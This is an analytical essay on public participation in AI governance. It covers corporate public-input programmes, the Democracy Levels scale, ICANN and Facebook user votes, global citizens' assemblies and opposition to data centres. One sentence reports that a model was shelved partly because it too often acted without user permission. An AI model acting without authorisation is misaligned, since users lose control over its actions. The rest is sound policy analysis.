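Both models were for research, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to train a model that it released. The change was easy to make and few people would oppose it, but the evidence that the public caused it is unusually good, because Anthropic's published constitution discouraged discrimination without focusing specifically on accessibility. Participants supplied something that the staff had left out.

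Anthropic used a different process for its January 2026 constitution, which replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, led the writing. The company says it sought comments from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. It describes no vote or lay panel. This may be partly because votes suit a list of short principles much better than a long, connected argument. But a panel could still have read a draft or chosen between two versions of a contested passage.

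Anthropic also collected views on a far larger scale in December 2025, when it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. Nearly 81,000 took part, but they were self-selected Claude users, so their number doesn't make them representative. The interviews also weren't about a particular rule or decision, so it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had acted on them.

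### OpenAI's grants and pilots

OpenAI announced its first such programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, in May 2023. It gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Some teams used small video discussions, and others wrote software to find statements that a divided group could accept. In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. The company planned to run pilots that would incorporate the teams' prototypes into "steering our models" (quoted by OODA Loop).

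The grants gave OpenAI methods and a team to develop them, but participants in the experiments had no right to influence the company's decisions. By early 2025 the company was running its own pilots, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the early results "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec, but OpenAI didn't say which.

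### OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025

The Model Spec is mostly the work of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, that dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and that people from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send in feedback. The Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override the hard rules, such as those against helping someone make a bomb. Defaults, such as the tone of an answer, apply until someone asks for something else.

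OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the Model Spec with the public's preferences, based on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, gave their reasons, and scored a set of criteria for a good response. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer. The fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

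OpenAI gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, which ranked the same four responses according to the document. Participants never saw the Model Spec, but on average they agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. If it counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree with people half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Running the ranker again without the Model Spec would help test this. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the document would account for only five of the 80 points.

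OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and drafted the changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed, but a researcher couldn't read the reasons of a million people. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions in both cases, and nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

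### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, reproduces one of the changes that OpenAI adopted, a useful clarification that left the policy much the same. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and makes clear that this applies to content about any politician, party or campaign.

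OpenAI turned down or postponed two more substantial requests. One was from the many participants who wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual political targeting on a huge scale. This seems reasonable, since someone judging one message to one voter can't see what ten million such messages might do. OpenAI had also downgraded persuasion in its risk framework four months earlier, so rules like this one mattered more. But OpenAI designed the study, and could have told participants about the risk and asked them again.

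A large share of participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but it postponed the change to do more research and product work. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that adult users would get erotica. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his defence of the decision against critics. OpenAI planned to introduce the feature in December, delayed it twice, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

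The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the reversal to several objections. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and investors saw little profit relative to the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company's system for predicting users' ages was also wrong about one time in ten.

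These are good reasons, and I doubt many participants would have ignored them. OpenAI noted that people had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Still, there is no sign that the public's preference had much effect at any stage. OpenAI held the same view before it asked the public, and changed course when people with more power over the company objected.

### Most influence where it matters least

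OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's suggested changes at higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy. Public input is therefore most likely to change defaults, which users can often change for themselves, and least likely to change hard rules, many of which protect people who aren't using the model, such as the potential victims of an attack.

Ovadya and colleagues set out nearly the opposite priorities to OpenAI's. They think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. OpenAI's caution has some basis, because a survey of 1,000 people shouldn't be enough to relax a rule against helping with weapons. But OpenAI could make it easier for the public to tighten a hard rule than to loosen one.

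### A record of why people disagree

OpenAI's researchers followed up the 2025 study with a public dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It contains around 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging responses to 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user had asked for it, while another called for Islamic context.

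The researchers then asked 982 people, including 685 from the original study, to rank new responses. When two responses had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, about 75% of the time, because averaging smooths out individual differences.

How the researchers combine the criteria also affects whose views count. In the fuller version of CoVal, a criterion's weight is its average rating, on a scale from -10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one participant writes in a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is also 10, because the other participants never saw it. A single enthusiast could therefore count for as much as 16 moderate supporters. The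 shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which often favours the dominant views.

CoVal lets outsiders examine where participants disagree and try other ways of combining their views. But Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so publishing them doesn't commit the company to follow any of them.

### Meta's forums

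Meta has run Deliberative Polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023 its Community Forum on generative AI brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most were willing to accept chatbots that seem human or draw on past conversations, as long as users know. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* bases the forum on the idea that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand the reasons for it. This gives participants much less power than a right to decide would, and Ovadya and colleagues note that Meta's forums only inform its policies and products.

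In November 2025 the lab ran a forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Freeman Spogli Institute reports that academics and non-profits, including CIP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants liked agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action.

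OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra ten months later, partly because the model too often acted without permission. OpenAI isn't listed as a partner in the 2025 forum, so the decision probably reflects a widespread preference for models that ask first rather than the forum's influence.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which the company updated in March 2026, lists the forum's findings but no product changes that resulted from them. Some of the findings would be easy to act on. For example, participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Each company could report whether its agents do this.

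The Stanford lab's associate director, Alice Siu, announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a broader agenda. The forum would be a good place for the original partners to explain what they did with the 2025 results.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has involved the public in writing tests for AI models. In *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, it announced that it would launch benchmarks with Anthropic at the 2026 summit in New Delhi. In October 2026 it published lessons from a free-expression test built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. Outsiders can run a test like this on a released model whether or not the developer wants them to, though the developer can ignore a bad score.

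### How much power did participants have?

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale of how far a company or government has handed a kind of decision to a democratic process. The examples below are invented and concern a rule about when an AI agent must ask its user for permission.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | Staff write the rule |
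| 1 | Informs the company | A panel gives advice, and staff write the rule as they see fit |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision, which the company can amend or veto only by a method or criteria it set beforehand | A panel writes the rule, and the company may reject it on published grounds |
| 3 | Binds the company, if the decision is feasible | The company must use the panel's rule unless it is illegal or technically impossible |
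| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the company | A panel must meet before the company releases a more autonomous agent |
| 5 | Also governs how and when such processes take place | Public bodies decide when panels meet and what they cover |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. They suggest that it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements, and level 3 if the company had also promised to adopt the result. Anthropic already had much of the procedure, since a consensus score with a cut-off is a clear rule for accepting statements. But it had not promised participants that the result would govern the commercial version of Claude.

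OpenAI's 2025 study also belongs at level 1. Staff chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to adopt. To reach level 2, OpenAI would have had to let participants approve actual wording and state, before the study, the grounds on which it could reject that wording.

Giving participants more power might not have improved the study. The framework also assesses whether a process is good enough to be given power, including whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate. OpenAI's participants considered each prompt in isolation. If their answers had been binding, the company could have been forced to allow tailored political messages without anyone having considered their combined effect. It makes sense to fix such problems before giving participants more power.

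Power and representativeness don't always go together. Meta's Oversight Board, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, makes binding decisions about individual posts but wasn't designed to represent Facebook's users. Meta's Community Forums do aim to be representative, but are rated level 1. Facebook once promised its users votes that would bind the company if turnout was high enough.

A company could also reach a high level on a trivial subject. A binding vote on a chatbot's greeting would give the public less influence than serious advice about releasing a dangerous model. The framework therefore rates each kind of decision separately, and a company that claims a level should say which decision it means.

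### Market research or a share in decisions?

An obvious worry is that these programmes are market research, or that they make decisions look legitimate without changing them. Some people inside AI companies have had similar worries. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. One practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another expected public engagement to lead to a better product and therefore more profit, and saw nothing wrong with that.

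Most interviewees sincerely wanted participation to benefit society. But it was expensive, it was often unclear who was responsible for it, and companies didn't reward people for doing it. Some companies preferred to consult experts. Publishing the methods could give away commercially useful information or attract bad publicity. General-purpose systems made participation harder, because people found it easier to discuss a particular product than a technology with many uses. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no decision-making power and that their involvement had little lasting effect.

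Twelve interviews are a small basis for conclusions about an industry, and all took place before the programmes described above. Companies have since become more open, at least about publishing material from these programmes. OpenAI published its participants' answers, and Huang and colleagues released their data and the code that produced the public constitution. The interview finding about decision-making power has held up much better.

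The companies give different reasons for seeking public input. OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, which is an argument for sharing control. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, said of the 2025 forum that technology serves people better when it is grounded in their feedback, a reason that would also justify market research.

Market research and oversight can be separated by who takes part and what the company owes them. Market research mostly concerns customers, and the company can keep the results to itself. Oversight has to include people who bear the risks without using the product, and they need an answer when the company rejects their advice. Anthropic's interviews with its own users are close to market research. OpenAI's 2025 study is somewhere in between, because the company published its reasons for refusing the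 two big requests but hadn't promised to do so, and participants had no way to respond.

OpenAI says that one aim of the study was to increase the legitimacy of its decisions, and it worried that a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy because people would find it hard to understand. There is nothing wrong with that aim, but if OpenAI wants credit for consulting the public, it should be able to name a decision that it would have made differently without the consultation. A clearer rule on political content is a small start.

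### Training, release and risk thresholds

Collective Constitutional AI affected what a research model learned, but no programme gave the public a say in whether to train a frontier model, pause its training or release it. OpenAI's public-input work has mostly dealt with the Model Spec, whereas the company's risk thresholds are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people to rank their concerns about AI. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* calls OpenAI a "committed audience" for the exercise. According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any single technical risk. They were especially worried that people would rely too much on systems they didn't fully understand. The recommendations included testing for overreliance, monitoring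 models' effects after release, and requiring evidence that companies enforce their own rules on acceptable use.

Six participants discussed the results with OpenAI at a roundtable. OpenAI said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable, and that it would consider the findings in its wider work on public input. It listened, as it had committed to do, but it didn't say which recommendations it accepted, so the participants couldn't hold it to any of them.

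Ovadya and colleagues say that companies could plausibly let a democratic process set the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. A company could start by having a panel review a draft threshold, with a duty to respond, rather than by holding a binding vote. This would still be level 1, but the decision would affect people who never chose to use the model.

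## Can participation built for territories reach a few global firms?

Someone would have to decide who is eligible to sit on a panel that reviews a developer's safety threshold. Drawing members only from the developer's users would exclude people who never use the model, whom many thresholds exist to protect. Cities and states seldom have this problem because their decisions mostly affect their own residents. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes assemblies in Brussels, including one on the city's rubbish, where 45 randomly chosen citizens draft proposals with 15 members of the regional parliament.

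### What a territory supplies

Brussels gave its assembly four advantages. It has a defined population to draw from. Its parliament can change the rules on waste, and some members of parliament attended the assembly. Inspectors and courts can make households and firms obey the new rules. Residents who think the parliament ignored them can vote against it in later elections. Even so, Internazionale points out that such assemblies depend on political institutions for money and legitimacy, and that elected politicians usually remain free to reject their proposals.

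An AI company has only a loosely defined population. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and probably the best-known advocate of citizens' assemblies, cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). But one person can hold several accounts or share one with a family, and a list of users leaves out bystanders, such as a hospital that has no account but whose database an agent breaks into.

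Binding a company can be easier than binding a parliament. President Macron couldn't commit French legislators to the climate convention's proposals, whereas Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and could commit the company quickly. He could reverse that commitment just as quickly unless somebody outside the company had a legal right to stop him. Companies have no enforcement system of their own that outsiders can use against them, so that right would have to come from a contract, a corporate charter or a statute, and a court in a particular country would have to enforce it.

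Customers can punish the company by canceling their subscriptions, and shareholders can do so by voting at annual meetings, but these options are close to useless for the hospital.

### Who would be entitled to a say?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, wherever they live. This seems to solve the problem of the missing population. Much of the appeal of global participation in AI rests on some version of this principle, because a few companies in California make decisions that could hurt people in Nairobi.

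The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision means giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost every question. Suppose people are to vote on whether a company releases an agent that is good at hacking. Releasing it would put hospitals abroad at risk, so their patients should have a vote. But if the vote goes against release, nothing happens to those patients, so they had no claim to one. Who should vote therefore depends on the result, which nobody knows beforehand. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But leaving an option off the ballot also affects people, so the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible item on the agenda might affect.

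Goodin accepted this conclusion. Because giving everybody a vote on everything is impractical, he also considered second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a smaller group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. For AI, these arrangements are arguably more promising than a universal vote. A hospital in Nairobi would probably gain more from a right to damages than from one vote among eight billion on a model's release.

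Others think it is wrong that everyone affected by a decision should get a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them gets a vote. On a rival view, people are owed a vote on the decisions that coerce them, typically the laws of a state that can fine or imprison them. This produces a short, familiar list of voters. It also gives nobody a vote inside OpenAI, because the company can close an account but can't jail anyone. People would get their say over AI through the laws that govern the company.

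The coercion view works well enough for Americans, but it does much less for people in countries with no practical authority over the developer, who can suffer from a release without being subject to the company or to American law. The view is also less clear-cut than it looks, since Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce foreigners too, so they are owed a say over a state's immigration rules. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) suggested a compromise, giving people power in proportion to what they have at stake. This seems the most sensible of the three as a moral view, but it is unworkable as a rule for drawing up an electoral roll, because people would first have to agree on how much each person stood to lose.

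### ICANN's worldwide election, 2000

People have tried to hold elections without a territory. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. In October 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, one for each of five regions. Anyone aged 16 or over with email and postal addresses could register, but had to confirm the registration with a code ICANN sent by post.

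About 158,000 people registered, about 76,000 activated their membership and 34,035 voted, or roughly one in 10,000 of the world's internet users at the time. Voters in Asia and the Pacific cast 17,745 ballots for their regional seat, while voters in Africa cast 130 for theirs, so an African ballot carried about 136 times the weight of an Asian one. Without the regional seats, though, African voters would have had almost no influence on the result. Turnout also depended heavily on who was campaigning. Registrations were especially high in Germany, where the press took an interest, and in Japan, where companies reportedly encouraged staff to sign up.

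The voters went beyond ICANN's preferred candidates and elected Karl Auerbach, an American engineer and outspoken critic of the organisation, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. In 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that worldwide elections were unworkable and that the organisation needed more support from governments and industry. The board then replaced the elected seats with seats filled by a nominating committee. Ordinary users got an advisory committee, which much later gained a role in choosing one director.

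Lynn had a point about the electorate, since an organised group small enough to fit in a few buses could have captured the African seat. But the board also had an obvious interest in ending elections that produced critics, and the voters had no way to stop the board from doing so.

Auerbach won one dispute with ICANN. He sued when it put conditions on his access to its financial records, and in July 2002 a Los Angeles court ordered ICANN to let him see them. Voters across the North American region had elected him to the board, but he got the records through Californian company law.

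### Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012

Facebook's experiment had a far larger electorate. After users protested new terms of service in February 2009, the company promised to put certain changes to a vote if more than 7,000 people commented on them. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users (approx.) | Turnout | Votes needed | Result |
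|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,654 | 200 million | 0.33% | 60 million | 74% for the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% against the changes |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1 billion | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% against the changes |

Facebook's last user vote was on a set of changes that included ending such votes. About 589,000 people opposed the changes and 80,000 supported them. The result would have bound the company only if 300 million people had voted in the week the vote was open, about 450 times as many as did. Among national elections, only India's had ever drawn that many voters. Facebook treated the result as advice and made the changes.

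Almost the same number of people voted in December 2012 as in April 2009, but turnout fell by four fifths because Facebook had grown. A percentage quorum becomes harder to reach as a service spreads to people who use it casually and don't care about its terms. The quorum also gave people who liked the changes a reason not to vote, because a ballot in favour would have helped the opponents reach it.

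Facebook could have learned what users thought without the hundreds of millions of votes its 30% rule required. In a random sample of 1,000 users, a result of 88% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The 668,872 votes cast can't be assumed to be that accurate, because people angry enough to find the voting page weren't typical users. A mini-public of a few hundred randomly chosen users, with time to learn what the changes meant, would have been better still. It's hard to believe that anyone at Facebook in 2012 expected the vote to reach the quorum.

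Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, campaigned for the 2012 votes and helped gather the comments needed to trigger them. He had also filed complaints against Facebook with the data protection regulator in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters. One of his later complaints led the EU's highest court to strike down the main legal arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States in 2015, and the court struck down its replacement in 2020. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over such transfers. One user's complaints, backed by a European statute, thus affected the company more than the votes of hundreds of thousands of users around the world, which didn't change Facebook's terms.

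### A global assembly to set the pace

A global citizens' assembly would deal with the problem of turnout by choosing its members by lottery instead of relying on a mass vote. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed one in September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. They argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies' leaders can't slow down just by agreeing that they should, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. The two races are connected, because the companies use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding rules at home.

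Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, which is a poor meal but a certain one, and the others would then go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, so they chase hares only if they stop trusting each other. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

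Invented payoffs make the difference clear. The numbers show how good each outcome is for you.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

In this stag hunt, a company does best by matching its rival. Going slowly is worth 4 rather than 3 if the rival also goes slowly, and racing is worth 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Let q be the probability that the rival goes slowly. Going slowly is then worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so going slowly is better when q is above two thirds. With five companies, assuming that one defector is enough to spoil things for the rest, each needs that much confidence that all four others will go slowly. If their choices are independent, that takes about 90% confidence in each of them, since 0.9⁴ is roughly two thirds. Companies can therefore end up racing even when they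 would all prefer that everyone go slowly.

If the 3 in the table were a 5, however, racing would be better whatever the rival did. A government would choose 5 if it believed that a lead in AI would be decisive and that it could survive the risks. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but the game depends on what decision-makers in Washington and Beijing believe, and some of them talk as if the number were 5. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which requires penalties because reassurance can't fix it.

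Tang's own account from a week earlier leans more towards penalties. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) takes as a model the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and argues that companies changed their refrigerants only once shared rules set a date. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which is a much stronger measure than a witness.

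If it is a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang say, the players need assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could verify whether a company is keeping to a slower pace. But the companies engage those evaluators and write the risk thresholds they judge against, so a rival has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government even less. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, also says outside testers need other tools alongside them to change what companies do.

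The witness would be an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the frontier companies and national governments. Landemore had set out a fuller plan on her own in August, for a global statement of what people want from AI. It would begin with a quick consultation through chatbots, followed by live online discussions among people from many countries. Local and national assemblies would come next, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The final stages resemble a proposal in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

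The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis showed that a worldwide lottery is feasible. It drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited several candidates in each place, and a second lottery picked one member per location, balancing the group by sex, age and other traits. The members met online for 68 hours with interpreters and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments were not obliged to consider the declaration, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

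If an assembly on AI shared out 100 seats by population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. This is fair to the people whom AI affects, but it would make the assembly awkward to present to the US Congress, which has legal authority over most of the leading developers and answers only to Americans. Organisers would also struggle to recruit the Chinese members, and to protect them if they criticised their government, without that government's cooperation. Washington might not then regard those members as independent.

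Landemore's August plan would not be legally binding. She compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades, and she concedes that states violate it daily. She expects refusal to have consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips. But states and companies would have to impose those consequences, because an assembly has no chips to withhold. Governments produced the Universal Declaration, and it gained much of its force when they later wrote its contents into treaties and national constitutions. She also names the UN as the natural convener, though it is an organisation of governments, which is hard to reconcile with the independence called for in the September proposal.

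### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the best-known objection to giving mini-publics this kind of authority. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that such authority requires all other citizens to defer blindly to a small group they didn't choose and can't remove.

She argues that the usual defence of mini-publics is inconsistent. Supporters say that the members mirror the population and that several days of evidence and discussion improve the members' opinions. But once those opinions have changed, the members no longer mirror the population. On Oregon's panel on prison sentences, for example, only three of the 24 members ended up backing a measure that most of the state's voters supported. A voter who still supported it could reasonably say that the panel no longer represented people like her.

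One reply is that if most of a random panel changed their minds after hearing the evidence, perhaps she would have too, had she been there. This works fairly well when the disagreement is about facts, but badly for someone who knows that her values are unusual and has good reason to expect that she would have been one of the three. She doesn't have to defer to politicians in the same way, because she can campaign against them and vote them out, but she has no such recourse against panellists, who go home when the panel ends.

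Lafont thinks mini-publics should be kept, but to challenge a policy, warn about a neglected problem or start a public debate, and that they should then have to persuade everyone else. Oregon's reviews fit this model, since the panel published its reasons and the voters made the decision. Ireland did the same on a larger scale when an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017 and a national referendum decided the matter the following year.

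No global electorate exists to ratify a global assembly's decision. With 100 members drawn from over eight billion people, the chance of being selected is about one in 80 million, so almost everyone would be deferring to others for life. Landemore's plan partly addresses this by including national referendums where possible, but they wouldn't be possible everywhere, least of all in China.

The objection is stronger for some of the assembly's possible jobs than for others. Setting the pace of AI means weighing danger against benefit, and people who weigh them differently have no particular reason to accept 100 strangers' answer. The objection is weakest when the assembly reports whether a company has kept to an agreed pace, because that is a matter of fact. But the assembly is least qualified for this job, which requires technical skill, access and no obvious loyalty to either side, not representation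 of humanity. A team of inspectors from several countries would probably do it better. The assembly makes most sense as a body that proposes a pace and argues for it in public, while governments make the agreement and inspectors check compliance.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* challenges temporary mini-publics on different grounds. It argues that politics consists of organised factions competing for power, and that a stable democracy needs people with lasting ties to one another. A union or a party can keep up pressure for ten years, which matters when the decision-maker is a company that would prefer to avoid the subject.

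### The citizens' track at the UN

The most developed attempt to attach lay participation to a global institution is Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Connected by Data, a campaign group that acts as its interim secretariat.

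The idea of a permanent global assembly that could cover AI goes back at least to 2024, when Landemore hoped the UN's Summit of the Future that September would be the moment to found one. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers launched one in New York alongside the summit, backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It started with climate and planned to begin on AI in early 2026. Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs the foundation that is trying to establish it, so they know the plans well but are not neutral about whether they will succeed.

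Connected by Data and two partners also wrote a paper on ways to organise global deliberation. One option, outlined in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is to give a group of experts a budget to commission deliberation on AI from existing bodies. For example, a standing climate assembly could examine AI's environmental effects. An existing body may already have a government that listens to it, which is an advantage over a new world assembly.

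The UN now has a process that could include a citizens' track. Its scientific panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the following week. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who co-led one of the sessions, describes the Dialogue as the way to turn the panel's evidence into direction for policymakers.

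So far the campaign seems to have gained supporters and attention, but no formal place in the process. It launched a white paper and held events around the Geneva meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to "support and facilitate a citizens' track", which suggests that Geneva had not created one. In September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This is respectable work for a young campaign, but even if it succeeded completely, citizens would be heard by a forum that has no power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

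### Data centres

People have had much more success where AI companies need land, water and electricity. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. About three quarters of that sum was for delayed projects, some of which will go ahead, but no citizens' assembly on AI has had a comparable effect.

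Opponents of data centres won some clear local victories in 2025. St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August, after a developer withdrew its plans. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September, just before a council vote it was expected to lose. In December the council of Chandler, Arizona, rejected another project 7–0. Residents had packed meetings in all three places. Those crowds were probably more hostile than the average resident, as in Britain's debate on GM crops. But a councillor facing re-election has reasons to listen to a crowd that a minister waiting for field trials did not have.

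Other victories mostly changed the terms on which projects went ahead. In August 2025 Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a huge complex linked to Amazon, largely because of worries about water in the desert city. The developer carried on outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. In September the board of Saline Township in Michigan voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a campus intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the small township settled, allowing the campus to go ahead with limits on its water use and about $14 million for farmland, fire services and other local causes.

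States have more leverage, since their regulators decide who pays for the power. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they request, even if they use less, so that households wouldn't have to pay for unneeded lines. In November, Georgia's voters voted out two utility commissioners by wide margins after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay its full power costs and not to ask towns for property-tax breaks. But in April Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill.

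All four things that Brussels supplied are present here. The residents are a known group, the council or commission can refuse, courts enforce the outcome (sometimes against the local body itself, as Saline Township found), and elections recur. But these decisions have almost no connection to the safety of the models. Officials can consider noise, water, traffic and the price of electricity, but a council that refused planning permission because the tenant's models mislead their users would probably lose in court. The building's location also has little effect on the model, since a company that can't build within Tucson's city limits can train the same system, with the same safeguards, a few miles away.

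Enough opposition could slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, and some people would welcome that. But when computing power is short, the company decides what to cut. It might postpone the next big training run or use less computing power for safety tests.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, could regulate the experiments themselves in 1977 because the laboratories, the bacteria and the people at risk were all in the city. A data centre's noise is also local, but a model's mistakes turn up wherever someone uses it. Legislatures can still influence model safety by regulating developers directly, as California's did with SB 53, and governments can do so through their purchasing. For example, Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that Americans chosen by lottery approve the behaviour documents that a model must follow to qualify for federal contracts.

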